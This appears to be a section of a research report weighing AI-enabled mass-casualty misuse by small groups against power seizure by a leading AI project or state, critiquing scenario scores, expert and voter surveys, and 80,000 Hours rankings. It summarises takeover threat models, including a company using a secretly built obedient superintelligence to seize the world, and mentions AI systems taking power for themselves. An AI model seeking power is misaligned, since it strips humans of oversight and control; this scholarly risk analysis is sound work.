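Martin took the parts of the survey that did not involve an AI takeover, which he dates to 2019, a year too early, and turned them into 13 more detailed stories. He scores each story out of 10 for plausibility and for severity, where a severity of 10 means that the events would certainly cause an existential catastrophe. He says the scores rest on "initial intuition and judgement" and are meant to show which stories deserve more research.

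These are the stories most relevant to the two dangers, with a war for comparison:

| Story | Main actor | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced weapons spread to small groups | Terrorists and militias | 5 | 8 |
| A company gains an unchallengeable monopoly | A callous AI company | 6 | 3 |
| Automation leaves most people without work or influence | Owners of automated companies | 6 | 4 |
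| A company seizes control of the world | An AI company afraid of less careful rivals | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency surveillance becomes permanent | Democratic governments | 3 | 4 |
| A totalitarian ideology spreads by persuasion | A coalition backed by China | 3 | 5 |
| One country conquers the world | China | 2 | 6 |
| A war with new weapons devastates the planet | China and the United States | 4 | 9 |

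Martin's plausibility and severity scores are compatible with the view that a leading AI project is the greater threat to the distribution of power. He finds it more plausible that small groups get devastating weapons than that a company seizes the world, and he gives the small groups' story twice the severity. But his severity score doesn't measure who ends up in charge. The terrorists in his story release a virus that kills more than half of humanity, and they gain no lasting power from it.

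The way he divides the stories also makes concentrated power look less likely. Six of the stories in the table are about a few people gaining control, and only one is mainly about small groups. Every extra detail makes a story less probable. If each of the six had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one happened would be about 26%, but each, scored separately, would look less likely than a single terrorist story with a 10% chance.

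The severity scores don't entirely fit his conclusions either. He gives the small groups' story an 8 out of 10, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe, yet his summary calls it unlikely to cause one by itself. He says he didn't score it higher because few people want to kill everyone and a poorly funded group would struggle to do so with a single attack. Those reasons seem to justify a score well below 8, unless he is counting what might happen after the first attack. He does argue that the weapons would remain available to anyone who wanted to stop civilisation from recovering.

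### A company with good motives

Martin's low score for the monopoly is weak evidence that a well-meaning leader would be safe, because the executives in his story ignore safety advice, cover up harm and manipulate governments. He explicitly leaves out a dominant company that cooperates with governments and honestly follows a responsible plan, and he is unsure whether its dominance would be bad.

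The scenario in which a company seizes the world is much closer to the claim. The company secretly builds a superintelligence that obeys it. Its leaders know that less careful competitors are close behind, so they take over the world economy, disable the armies that resist and set up a government to prevent dangerous AI. Over the years this government becomes oppressive and impossible to change.

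Martin gives the story a plausibility of 3 because few companies would want to do this and secrecy would be hard to keep. He gives it a severity of 4 because leaders with this motive would probably want humanity to survive. He thinks the most damaging takeovers would come from people who were already malevolent, and that good intentions therefore lower the danger. But he still calls it "extremely foolish" to rely on the good motives of a project that could do such a thing.

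All of Martin's scores are based on the assumption that AI advances gradually over 10 or 20 years and mostly does what its owners want. He writes that totalitarian takeovers become a greater concern if AI improves very quickly while staying obedient, a combination he considers fairly unlikely. But that combination is what would give a leading project a decisive advantage. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely therefore has reason to raise Martin's scores for companies and states, but less reason to change his score for terrorists, who could do great damage even if AI advances gradually.

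He himself concludes that war is the greatest of these threats and that mass terrorism may be comparable. The race between China and the United States helps cause the worst war in his report, so racing could be very dangerous even if it did not lead to a dictatorship or an attack by a small group.

### AI researchers rate the two almost equally

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A larger share chose those answers for the spread of false information.

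These figures allow only an indirect comparison, because AI Impacts did not ask respondents to choose between the two scenarios. A respondent could be extremely concerned about both and still think one is a hundred times more likely. The scenario about rulers also covers governments that are already authoritarian, such as China's, and leaves out a company or a democracy that gains a large lead.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results of such surveys. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but put the date for automating all human occupations at 2116. Some gap is reasonable, since employers might be slow to use AI that could do a job, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording. The tie at 73% could easily disappear if the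 question about rulers mentioned companies instead.

Some participants have criticised the AI Impacts survey for vagueness. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey's questions about human extinction never explained how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's criticism applies less to the questions about viruses and rulers, which name a mechanism, but they also leave respondents to imagine how capable the AI is.

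### What did experts and voters think in October 2023?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports separate ratings for likelihood and impact, which AI Impacts had combined into a single level of concern. Ross Gruetzemacher, who also led the report on the race simulations, and his colleagues surveyed 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered US voters in October 2023. For each of 18 scenarios, respondents estimated the chance that it would happen in the next decade or two, then rated its impact on society from negligible to catastrophic.

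Several of the scenarios resemble the two dangers, but none of them matches the claim about a leading project:

| Scenario | What respondents judged | Why it is a poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Company power | "monopolies or concentration of power in a small number of companies" | A company can have great influence while courts and voters can still restrain it |
| Global power shift | An AI advantage for one or more countries that favours authoritarianism | It leaves out companies, and democracies that stay democratic abroad but not at home |
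| Dystopia | Advanced AI overtakes governments and imposes a system most people reject | The AI takes power, and its owners may have none |
| Terrorist attack | At least one major attack with a biological or chemical weapon made with AI | It doesn't distinguish thousands of deaths from millions |

A respondent could reasonably rate company power as more likely than a terrorist attack because a few technology companies were already very rich. That rating would be weak evidence that the respondent expected any of them to escape state control. The results would be more useful if the question had described company power that nobody could take away.

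Voters rated the 18 risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did. The difference was especially large for the impact of misuse, which covered two kinds of terrorist attack and major cyberattacks. Relative to the other risks, voters also considered misuse more likely than experts did, but that difference was smaller and much less certain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't tell whether voters were too alarmed by terrorism, an emotive subject, or experts were too relaxed about technology they were helping to build.

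Experts and voters both considered existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely but more damaging than the others. Experts who expected great harm from a shift towards authoritarianism also tended to expect it from existential scenarios. This pattern was weaker among voters, but those who rated misuse as likely tended to rate geopolitical conflict as likely too. These associations can't show which danger is greater.

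When asked who should manage the risks, only about 15% of experts and 26% of voters chose AI companies, while more than half of each group preferred international bodies and treaties. That suggests little trust in companies to police themselves, but a person can distrust a company's safety testing without fearing that the company will take over a country.

The sample of experts was small and may be unrepresentative. The researchers emailed about 8,000 people and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. The participants were experts in machine learning, and few of them are likely to know much about how coups succeed or how terrorists acquire weapons.

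### Why does 80,000 Hours rank power concentration higher?

In November 2026 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration among its "core problems" and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities". At first this looks like a clear ranking. But it also listed engineered pandemics as a core problem, and a pandemic is the most likely way for a small group to kill a very large number of people. Taken together, the two entries relevant to malicious use rank about as high as power concentration does. (Engineered pandemics can also come from states and laboratory accidents, so that entry is broader than malicious use.)

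The website's topics overlap too. Its archive for catastrophic AI misuse includes a September 2026 podcast episode with Grace and Tom Davidson about whether AI will take power or people will use it to take power first. Anyone who counted articles by topic to see what worries the organisation most would therefore put some under the wrong danger.

More importantly, 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it ranks problems not only by danger but also by how many people already work on them and how much progress people could make. It knows of only a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who work on it full time. Suppose two problems are equally dangerous and equally hard, but 2,000 people work on one and 50 on the other. An extra person would probably achieve more on the second, so a career adviser should rank it higher.

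80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory" and says the size of the problem is highly uncertain. It recommends that most people keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. It rates a third danger highest, that of AI systems taking power for themselves. This agrees with the 2020 survey, in which respondents assigned about half the probability to misaligned AI.

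### Other public judgements

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use (including biological weapons and cyberattacks), malfunctions and systemic risks. It summarises the evidence on each risk but does not rank malicious use against the seizure of power by a leading project. The space it gives each risk is a poor guide to how the risks rank, because researchers can test whether a model helps beginners with biology far more easily than whether it would help a president carry out a coup.

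Dario Amodei compares the two dangers directly and worries more about the seizure of power. This is the clearest ranking by anyone who runs a frontier project, but he gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he thinks a seizure is more likely, would be worse, or both.

His position could bias him in either direction. Putting the Chinese Communist Party first supports the export controls he wants and helps justify American companies' efforts to stay ahead, but putting AI companies on the same list invites regulation of his own company.

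### How many independent opinions are there?

Several of the main texts on power concentration come from the same few people, so a warning that appears in all of them reflects fewer independent opinions than it seems. Rose Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. Davidson also helped with the profile and co-wrote both Forethought reports on how AI research could speed itself up. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, works at Forethought.

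The surveys are connected. Gruetzemacher and Vael Gates, who worked on the study of experts and voters, had earlier given feedback on the survey by Clarke and colleagues. Martin used that survey's results and unpublished comments to choose his stories, so his report helps explain the survey but can't independently confirm its results.

The overlap among these authors makes the number of texts a bad measure of expert agreement, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong. A new field usually starts with a few people who read one another's drafts, and a reader can check a calculation about AI workforces without trusting its authors. The number of experts who warn about terrorism is also a bad measure, because biologists, intelligence agencies and police forces have studied it for decades.

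Even people who work on power concentration disagree about what they fear most. Some expect the head of an AI company to seize power, and others a head of state. Some worry about deliberate plots, while others think people could lose their influence through economic change without anyone planning it. They also disagree about whether several thousand people sharing unchecked power would count as extreme power concentration. A survey that didn't define the phrase would therefore combine answers to different questions.

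### What should the next survey ask?

Respondents answered the two autumn 2023 surveys when GPT-4 was the most capable model, long before AI agents broke into companies or the US government talked of owning shares in frontier projects. Some would probably now rate small groups as more dangerous, and some would be more afraid of companies and presidents. Their 2023 answers don't show which change would be larger.

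A better survey would separate the actor from the outcome. It could ask for the probability of each of these events within ten years:

- A small group outside the frontier projects uses AI to kill at least a million people.
- Such a group uses AI to take control of a country and keeps it for at least a year.
- An accident or attack involving a frontier project's AI kills at least a million people.
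- The people who control a frontier project use it to take control of a country, and nobody can remove them for at least a year.

The second and fourth answers would directly compare the threats to the distribution of power, while the first and third would compare the damage. Researchers could repeat the questions and ask respondents to assume that AI capability doubles every month for a year, to find out how much of the disagreement depends on whether respondents expect an intelligence explosion. They could also vary how far ahead the leading project is and how many close rivals it has, to test beliefs about racing that no existing survey measures.

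The choice of respondents would matter as much as the questions. AI researchers can estimate how capable the systems will be, but historians of coups know more about why soldiers obey, and biologists know more about why attacks fail. Each group could answer separately, read the others' reasons and then answer again. If the biologists became less worried about terrorists after reading the historians, or the historians less worried about coups after reading the AI researchers, their reasons would probably be more useful than the final percentages.
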